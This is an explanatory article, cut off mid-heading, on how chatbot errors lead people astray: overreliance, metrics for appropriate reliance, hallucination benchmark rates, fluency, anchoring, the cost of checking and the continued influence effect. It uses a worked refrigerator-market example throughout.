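# How incorrect AI claims persist and spread into human judgement and work

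## How a model's error reaches a human decision

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, draft reports and check calculations. A model usually adds reasons, steps or supporting details to its answer, and these tend to read well whether or not the answer is right. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may put it in a document, and colleagues may then act on it without knowing that it came from a chatbot. Correct answers spread in the same way, so any assessment of the harm has to include the benefits too.

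### One wrong figure, from chatbot to lease

In a hypothetical case, an analyst works for a company that sells refrigerators to restaurants. The company is thinking of renting a warehouse in a new region, where restaurants own about 48,000 refrigerators, and the analyst asks a chatbot what share of them the owners replace each year. The chatbot answers 17%, explaining that a restaurant refrigerator lasts about six years, so roughly one in six needs replacing in any given year. The arithmetic is fine, but these refrigerators last about sixteen years, so the true share is about 6%.

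The analyst finds the explanation convincing and writes in a memo that the region buys 8,000 replacement refrigerators a year, with the six-year lifetime in a footnote. A colleague copies "8,000 units a year" onto a slide, drops the footnote and gives the analyst's department as the source. The manager, who knows that the warehouse pays for itself above 5,000 units, signs the lease. With the true lifetime of sixteen years, the market is only 3,000 units. A month later a supplier mentions the correct lifetime and the analyst corrects the memo, but nobody corrects the slide. When the analyst next estimates demand, for a neighbouring region, the estimate is still too high.

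This story has four steps: the model errs, a person accepts the error, the claim persists, and the claim spreads. The steps can happen in a different order (the slide was finished before the supplier called), and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The model's error was a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists documented examples, including nonexistent court precedents and an invented policy of reduced fares for bereaved passengers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report reviews the research on advanced AI and has over 100 expert contributors.

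The analyst relied on the chatbot. Reliance means acting on or adopting a model's output, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. An analyst with a deadline may distrust the chatbot and use its figure anyway, while another may think highly of it and still look up the lifetime. Overreliance is adopting an output that is wrong, as the analyst did here. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, and it can be just as expensive. If the chatbot had given the correct 6% and the analyst had preferred a hunch of 17%, the company would have signed the same lease. Appropriate reliance means adopting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, and researchers have several formulas for scoring it.

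Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Both forms predate chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite research on aviation and monitoring tasks in which people made both kinds of error. They also report evidence from AI-assisted medical diagnosis and other decisions, and describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

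Overreliance is an outcome, and automation bias is only one possible cause of it. The analyst had no contrary evidence on the first day, so accepting the figure was a failure to check, perhaps a reasonable one given how long checking would have taken. If the supplier's figure of sixteen years had already been in the analyst's inbox, automation bias would be the better description.

Persistence is the continued effect of a wrong claim after someone has corrected it or the AI is no longer in use. In the example, the second estimate shows persistence because it is still too high even though the analyst has the right lifetime by then. Persistence is hard to observe because researchers have to return to the same people later, and Bengio and colleagues found little research that follows people through sustained chatbot use.

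Propagation is the spread of a wrong claim to further documents, people or decisions. It happens at handoffs, where one person or model passes work to the next. The analyst's memo did not mention the chatbot, and the colleague's slide omitted the assumed refrigerator lifetime. The manager may well have known how long a restaurant refrigerator lasts, but saw only a number with a department's name under it and had no assumption to question.

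The rates at each step multiply. Suppose that a model errs in 5 answers out of 100, that people accept 60% of the wrong ones, and that 70% of the accepted errors get past a colleague's review. About 2 wrong claims per 100 answers then reach the manager (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.021). In a real calculation, the last rate has to describe the errors that the first person missed, which are harder to see. A reviewer who catches most errors in a random sample may catch few of these.

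### Explanations that support an answer and explanations that report its origin

An "explanation" of a model's answer can mean reasons why the answer is correct or a report of what actually produced it. The second kind is called a faithful explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use the word in the first sense, for the supporting details that a model gives along with its answer, without assuming that those details describe how the model arrived at it.

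Suppose the chatbot's 17% came from a passage about ice machines in its training data, and the model generated the six-year lifetime only because it fitted the number. The explanation then supports the answer but isn't faithful to how the model produced it. A faithful explanation would have mentioned ice machines, and the analyst would have stopped reading there. If the model instead started from a six-year lifetime and divided, the explanation is faithful, but the answer is just as wrong. Faithfulness is therefore separate from truth. A reader who sees only the text can't directly check how the number arose, and needs outside information to check whether the premise holds. Testing for faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself.

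An unfaithful explanation can still help people catch an error if it contains a claim they can check. The only such claim in the chatbot's reply was the six-year lifetime, and a manufacturer's data sheet would have shown that it was wrong. Kim and colleagues note that some researchers expected explanations to reduce overreliance for this reason, but that many earlier studies found people relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether or not the reliance was warranted. One likely reason is that many people do not read explanations closely and judge them by fluency or superficial signs of expertise.

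### How often current models assert false things

The answer depends heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual recall on which a model may decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A wrong answer lowers a model's net score, but declining does not.

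The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition, defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. "Guessing rate" is a plainer name, because it measures how often a model that failed to answer correctly gave a wrong answer instead of holding back.

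Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

None of these is an overall error rate, because the calculation leaves out every question that the model got right. For four models the published scores are enough to work out the rest, to within a point or so:

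| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model of the four, has the highest guessing rate in the table but gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to guess at. Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong, but it leaves half the questions without a full answer. The last column comes closest to what an analyst with an answer already on the screen wants to know, which is how likely that answer is to be false. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, which implies that it answered between 12% and 20%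 of all questions wrongly.

These shares probably overstate the errors in everyday use, because the questions are hard and Artificial Analysis removed those that models had largely mastered from the current edition. Results for the same model can also differ greatly between tests. Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test, compared with the 50% Artificial Analysis measured. OpenAI briefly changed the published figure to 2%, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items, so people outside the company cannot tell how much of the gap comes from easier questions and how much from a different definition of hallucination.

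Models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gave more than six correct answers for each wrong one, on a harder set of questions.

### When following the model is sensible

Models are now often right where experts are wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a checkable answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars. The organisers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. After consulting the experts who supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own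 solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. A physicist who overruled the model at each disagreement would have relied on it too little.

The case for deferring to a model can be strong. Suppose an analyst answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the model will be right on 19 of those and the analyst on 4. An analyst who always defers will make 5 errors, and one who never defers will make 20. Someone who could tell the 4 from the 19 would make only one error, on the question both got wrong. Overruling the model therefore reduces errors only if the person can recognise the particular cases in which it has failed, and a well-written explanation for each of the 23 answers makes those cases harder to recognise.

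The mistakes that remain may also be harder to see. In the physics test, the weaker models made some errors that Chandra and colleagues thought would be obvious to an expert, such as applying formulas for five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made subtler errors. On one problem, it took its starting data from a relevant published paper, although the problem specified different data. Anyone who checked only that the paper was real and on the right subject would have missed the error. In the same test, GLM 5.3, a weaker model, made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the set.

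Errors are easier to catch in physics problems with checkable answers than they were in the refrigerator question. Nobody in the company had a reference solution, and no disagreement prompted anyone to recheck the premise. Even if deference is right on average, we still don't know what happens to the errors in such a setting.

Researchers study that problem in several ways. Theory provides definitions and predictions, such as when a person should overrule an adviser, but cannot establish how people behave. Tests without human readers can measure how often a model repeats an error, defends it or passes it to another model. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation by giving some participants a wrong answer with an explanation and others the same answer without one, though often with low stakes and far more wrong answers than users normally see. Trials with physicians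 and other professionals test people with real expertise, usually on prepared cases. Court rulings and retracted papers show that some errors reach finished work, but nobody knows how many others people caught earlier. Surveys and field studies cover ordinary work at scale but seldom follow a single claim. An organisation can follow one by planting a known mistake, called a seeded error, and recording where it stops.

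## Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

In most experiments on AI advice, participants judge each case alone, see the AI's recommendation, and then keep or change their answer. The researchers know the correct answer to every case and include some on which the AI is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, where 200 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake.

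Unless participants answer a question before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether those who end up agreeing with the AI followed it or already held the same view. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured how appropriately people relied on AI advice, and 20 of them used two or more steps, such as an answer before the advice and another after it. However, people who have committed to an answer may hold on to it, and most people who ask a chatbot something have not written down an answer first. These experiments may therefore understate how readily people accept advice in ordinary use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, discuss an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that compared asking for an answer first with showing the advice from the start. Fogliato's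 team found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be re-examined.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a person judges 100 cases with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person always keeps their first answer when it matches the AI's, and sometimes switches when it doesn't.

| | Cases | Right before advice | Right after advice |
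|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person right at first | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI right, person wrong at first | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| AI wrong, person right at first | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| AI wrong, person wrong at first | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 100 | 60 | 78 |

The person's correct answers rise from 60 to 78 overall, but fall from 10 to 4 on the 20 cases where the AI is wrong. An employer who saw only the total would not know that this person now misses most of the AI's errors, including six they would have got right alone, or that the AI scores 80 by itself. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the field. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 16 of them reported it.

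Asking people how much they trust the AI doesn't fill the gap. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (a correlation of 0.425). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions with one group, and those students learned the correct answer every time. 61% of them still adopted its answer to the fifth question, but when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7.

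A trust scale can also miss a change in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw which words in each review had influenced the AI. They accepted more right advice than the others, but the two groups' trust ratings were almost identical (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7).

### How far people move towards the advice

The switch rate measures how often people give way when they disagree with the AI:

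switch rate = first answers that the person changed to match the AI ÷ first answers that differed from the AI

In the example, the person disagrees with the AI 40 times and switches to its answer 30 times, so the switch rate is 75%. The rate would be the same whether those switches were the 30 helpful ones, for a final score of 90, or included all 10 harmful ones, for a score of 70.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way. The weight of advice, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses for forecasts, is the fraction of the distance that they cover:

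weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst in the refrigerator company had first guessed that restaurants replace 8% of their refrigerators a year, and settled on 14% after the chatbot suggested 17%. The weight of advice would be 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. Zero means the person kept their first estimate, and one means they fully adopted the advice. Values outside that range are possible, and the measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With the same advice, an analyst who dropped just two percentage points, from 16% to 14%, would score −2.

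The true figure was about 6%, so an analyst who gave the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.67 moved away from the truth. Whether a high weight is good depends on the advice, so researchers have to compare weights across good and bad advice before they can judge whether reliance is appropriate.

### Correcting errors and keeping right answers

Schemmer and colleagues use two ratios, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

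relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

The person in the example scores 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, on relative AI reliance and 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4, on relative self-reliance. Someone who always followed the AI would score 1 and 0, and someone who never did would score 0 and 1, so neither ratio means much alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off between the two. Explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

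Both ratios cover only the 40 disagreements. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the other 60 cases because an answer that never changed doesn't show whom the person relied on. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a right answer and one that fails to help a person who was already wrong. That distinction is fair for assigning blame, but the ratios miss 10 of the 22 errors that remain in the example, the ones that the person and the AI both made. The AI didn't cause those errors, but it confirmed them, and a person may see less reason to check an answer the AI agrees with.

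### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two things that the ratios mix: how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and how inclined the person is to accept advice of any kind. Let H be the rate of agreement with right advice and F the rate of agreement with wrong advice. The measure of discrimination is

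d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 92.5% becomes 1.44. A d′ of zero means that the person agrees with right and wrong advice equally often.

In the example, the person finally agrees with right advice in 74 of 80 cases (92.5%) and with wrong advice in 16 of 20 (80%). That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is weak discrimination. Some of that discrimination came before the advice, since the person's first answers already matched the AI in 50 of the 80 cases where it was right and 10 of the 20 where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.32.

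*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting only disagreements. H is then the share of right opposing advice that the person adopts (24 of 30), and F is the share of wrong opposing advice that the person adopts (6 of 10). The result is almost the same here, 0.59, but the two versions can differ a good deal in other data, so a study should state which one it uses.

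The inclination to accept advice is the response bias:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A negative bias means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive bias means they lean towards rejecting it. On disagreements, the person in the example scores about −0.55. People in real experiments seem to lean the other way. Across ten datasets, including ones on diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos, Berger and colleagues found that when the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a bias of about +0.6. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so these participants lost more by refusing good advice than by accepting bad advice.

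How far someone *should* rely on advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same mathematics to people who check AI-assisted work. There, H is the share of unsupported statements the checker corrects, and F is the share of true statements the checker wrongly changes. The paper treats overreliance as a standard too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. Letting a doubtful adjective through may be sensible in a newsletter, but the same leniency with a drug dose would be reckless.

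Small samples make d′ hard to estimate. A checker who finds all four errors in a document has an H of 100%, and z is then infinite. Researchers usually correct for this by adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Even the example's 100 cases are too few to estimate one person's d′ precisely. If the cases are independent, a rough 95% interval around the d′ of 0.6 runs from about −0.15 to 1.35. It is this wide mostly because the AI was wrong only 20 times. Researchers therefore have to pool data from many people and many cases.

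### Confidence after advice

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. A common score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, so lower scores are better.

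The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked 70 people to judge short news items as true or fake, before and after a stage in which most items came with AI advice. Their confidence rose by 6 points out of 100, while their accuracy fell from 74.4% to 71.8%. The Brier score barely moved, from 0.222 to 0.221, so it would not have revealed either change on its own.

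A person can be well calibrated without being able to catch errors. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who copies all its answers and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never rejects a wrong answer.

### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

The person in the example scored 78, while the AI alone would have scored 80. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of reliance lead to contradictory conclusions about whether the person followed the AI too little or in the wrong cases. Scoring below the AI suggests too little reliance, but in 16 of their 22 errors, the person ended up agreeing with wrong advice, which suggests too much.

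Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and who chooses between the two answers as well as that information allows. The framework needs four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In the example it is 80.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. It cannot exceed 90 here, because in 10 cases both available answers are wrong.
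- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if obliged to switch as often as the person did, which was in 75% of disagreements.
- The observed score is 78.

Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, and comes from switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the observed score, and comes from switching in the wrong cases. They express each as a fraction of the difference between the baseline and the benchmark.

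Suppose each case contains enough evidence to reveal who is right. The ideal decision-maker then switches in 30 of the 40 disagreements and scores 90. The person also switched 30 times, so reliance loss is zero. Discrimination loss is (90 − 78) ÷ (90 − 80), or 1.2, and a total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline. The person switched in 6 cases where they shouldn't have and failed to switch in 6 where they should have, so general advice to trust the AI less, or more, would not address the problem.

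The diagnosis changes if the cases contain no clue about when the AI is wrong. The AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the best policy is to switch to its answer every time and score 80, which means the person relied on it too little. The diagnosis therefore depends on how much a careful reader could have known, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. Guo and colleagues use an upper and a lower estimate. The upper one treats every case as unique, which credits the ideal decision-maker with too much knowledge, and the lower one groups similar cases together.

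A reanalysis of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law-school admission test found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In hotel-review data from Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing from the participants' answers. We can't learn much from an experiment like that about whether people and AI do better together.

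The framework measures payoffs instead of counting errors, so siding with the AI lowers the payoff less when the odds were nearly even than when there was strong evidence against it. It also defines "overreliance" differently, as switching more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Under Schemmer and colleagues' simpler test, reliance is appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The person in the example fails that test by three cases.

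### Agreement, spontaneous switching and error rates

The person in the example ends up agreeing with the AI in 90 of 100 cases, but in 60 of those they already agreed before the AI gave any advice. A study that recorded only final answers would therefore greatly overstate the AI's influence. In Yao's experiment, participants ended up agreeing with wrong advice 58% of the time, but they had moved towards it in only 29% of cases.

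The choice of denominator matters as much, because two studies that observed identical behaviour may report very different "overreliance rates". In the example, people's final answers agreed with the AI in 16 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, a rate of 80%. People gave up a right answer in 6 of the 10 cases where they had one and the advice was wrong, a rate of 60%. Dividing the same 6 by all 40 disagreements, a formula that Raees and Papangelis list, gives 15%.

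A score that combines right and wrong advice can also hide whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. The score rose because participants followed right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%).

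Some people would have changed their answer even without advice. Yao included cases with no AI advice, and participants changed 3.1% of their answers in those cases, compared with 19.9% when they saw advice. Jones and colleagues estimated the rate of chance switching with a formula. They assumed that a person who is certain never switches by chance and that one who has no idea switches half the time, which gives a chance rate of (1 − confidence) ÷ 2. They had picked the questions on which students were least confident, and the chance rate averaged 40%. The 61% who followed the unreliable chatbot should therefore be compared with 40% rather than zero.

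About 1 of the 24 corrections in the example would have happened without the AI at Yao's rate, compared with 12 at Jones and colleagues' rate. Question difficulty explains part of the gap. The formula also assumes that an unsure person guesses at random again, but people asked the same question twice within minutes may repeat their first answer. A group that answers the same questions as the advised group, twice and without advice, is the safer control.

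Participants in experiments usually see far more AI errors than users would in normal use. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but selected the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. Yao included 10 errors among 25 items and warned that the overall rates do not describe normal use. Raising the error rate makes sense because, if an AI errs 5% of the time, a participant who judges 20 cases will see only one error on average.

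As a side effect, overall results depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose the person in the example still has 92.5% accuracy after right advice and 20% after wrong advice, but the AI is right only half the time. Accuracy is then 56% both before and after the advice, so the AI looks useless. If the AI is right 95% of the time, accuracy rises from 62% to 89%. Readers can calculate overall accuracy for any AI error rate if the study reports results for right and wrong advice separately.

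The conversion assumes that people behave the same way when errors become rarer, but they may not. Jones and colleagues found that students grew warier of an unreliable chatbot when they learned the correct answer after each question, but not without this feedback. Participants who see many errors and hear about each one may therefore be more careful than people at work.

### After the second answer

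All of these measures end with the participant's second answer. They suit tasks with one correct answer, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little to adapt them to generated text, where a reply can contain both correct and incorrect claims. Most of the studies they reviewed also treat each decision in isolation.

The refrigerator analyst's first mistake would count as one acceptance of wrong advice. The slide, the lease and the second estimate would not affect the score. An analyst who accepted the same 17% but deleted it an hour later would get the same score, and so would one whose colleague caught it before the manager saw the slide. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to track the claim after the decision.

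## Why people accept wrong explanations and go on believing them

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied why people accept false claims and why they keep using them after a correction. Most of their experiments used trivia, news reports or invented stories, so applying the results to a chatbot's answers takes some inference. They have linked acceptance to fluency, familiarity, anchoring and the effort of checking. They call people's continued reliance on a claim after it has been corrected the "continued influence effect".

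### Fluency and familiarity

*Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) reviews experiments showing that people treat fluency, the ease with which they take in a message, as a sign of truth, even when it comes from the presentation alone. Reber and Schwarz found that readers were more likely to judge a statement true when it appeared in high colour contrast. Other researchers found similar effects for rhymes and familiar accents, and readers noticed fewer misleading questions when the font was easy to read.

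People also tend to believe a claim more after encountering it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) describes an experiment in which students read rumours about campus life up to nine times. Their belief rose with each repetition, though by less each time. *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect can last for months and occurs even among people whose knowledge contradicts the claim. For example, people who know that deer meat is called venison still find "Deer meat is called veal" more believable if they have read it before. Judging whether the statement was true when they first read it protected them against the effect.

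Fluency and repetition are often useful cues, since a claim that many people repeat is more likely to be true than one that nobody else believes. But fluency is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy, and repetition misleads when every copy has the same origin. Weaver and colleagues showed people the same statement several times from a single source. The more often people read it, the more common they thought the belief was. A manager who sees "8,000 units a year" in a memo, on a slide and in a budget may count three sources, though all three figures came from one chatbot answer.

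A coherent story has a similar advantage, because each part makes the others more plausible. The six-year lifetime and 17% replacement rate that the chatbot gave amount to a single claim, since one can be calculated from the other, yet they seem to support each other.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen. In the best-known experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65.

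The wheel's number carried no information, so any movement towards it was a mistake. A chatbot's figure usually carries some information, so an analyst who moves towards it may be anchored or may be giving sensible weight to advice. The weight-of-advice formula gives the same score in both cases.

If people anchor on a figure, it should shift their estimates even when they reject it, and shift them more when they have not yet formed a view. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which explanations anchored people who saw them before making their own judgement. The paper discusses, as one alternative, a system that presents evidence for and against several options and recommends none.

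Another way to reduce overreliance is to make people wait or think before they see the AI's explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

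### The cost of checking

People may also accept an answer because checking it is not worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice of this kind, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A simple version of the argument is that a person should check if

p × L > C

where p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and C is the cost of checking.

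Suppose the probability of an error, p, is 5%, an error would take the analyst 60 minutes to fix, and a check takes 5 minutes. Checking saves the analyst 3 minutes on average (0.05 × 60), less than the 5 it takes, so it is rational to skip it. If the error would also take up 300 minutes of colleagues' time, checking saves the group 18 minutes on average (0.05 × 360), well over the 5 it takes. The analyst's own saving is still only 3 minutes, so an analyst who counts only their own time will skip the check and pass on errors, even when checking would save the group time.

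Checking is worthwhile for the analyst when p is above 8.3% (5 ÷ 60), and for the group when it is above 1.4% (5 ÷ 360). The error rates worked out earlier from Artificial Analysis' test were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 21% for Claude Opus 5.5. At those rates, the analyst would gain from checking Claude's answers but not Gemini's, while the group would gain from checking both.

The inequality assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of them, the group's expected saving falls to 9 minutes, which still justifies the check. Underestimating p can do more damage. If a fluent explanation convinces the analyst that the risk is only 1%, the group's expected saving appears to be 3.6 minutes, and even an analyst who cares about colleagues' time will skip the check.

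Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the person's strategy instead of the outcome, based on whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. By that standard, someone who skips a check that isn't worth making can rely appropriately on an answer that turns out to be wrong.

#### Testing the cost of checking with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze as an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

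People who saw only the AI's suggestion followed wrong ones more often on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions about as often as with no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version.

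Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. That is hard to explain if overreliance is purely an automatic bias, although it doesn't show that people estimate p and L accurately. These participants lost out on the payment themselves when they were wrong, whereas at work much of the harm from a mistake may fall on someone else.

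The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, such as a route through a wall. The refrigerator explanation had no visible flaw, because its false premise looked like any other fact.

#### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. For example, a person can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading a sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia. But highlighted words of praise in a film review are not enough to verify that the reviewer liked the film, because the criticism may be in the next paragraph.

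Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had come out, so the pattern needs testing on new experiments.

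If they are right, whether an explanation is faithful matters less for a single decision than whether the reader can check it. A useful explanation lowers C in the inequality. If the chatbot had linked to a manufacturer's data sheet, a check might have taken one minute instead of five, and the analyst's expected saving of three minutes would have justified it. A polished paragraph without a source may reduce the perceived risk but not the time a check takes.

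### What happens after a correction

People often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after it has been corrected, even if they remember and accept the correction. This is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993) demonstrated it in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, using Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's set of reports about a warehouse fire.

In one experiment, 81 students read the reports in order. For most of them, an early report said that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some later read that the closet had been empty. Others read this and also learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson. After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions about the fire, many of which required them to infer what had happened. The averages were:

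| What the students read | Inferences that fit the paint-and-gas story | Direct references to paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who received it could recall it. When the correction also gave another cause for the fire, the inferences fell about three-quarters of the way to the level of students who had never read about the paint and gas. But students' accounts of the fire still referred directly to the paint and gas almost as often.

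A false claim seems to need a role in the story to have this effect. In another experiment, the paint and gas were goods on sale in a shop across the street. Most students remembered them, but the group averaged only 1.13 inferences that fitted the paint-and-gas story, compared with 3.40 among students who had read that the materials were in the closet and then that it was empty. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that students corrected immediately made as many inferences from the false claim as those corrected later.

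These results suggest that an error will last longer if it comes with an explanation. The six-year lifetime gave the analyst an explanation for the 17% and could be used in other estimates. Lewandowsky and colleagues also cite evidence that a false claim becomes harder to correct after people have explained to themselves why it might be true. Experiments with chatbots are needed to test whether their errors persist in the same way.

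#### Corrections that work better

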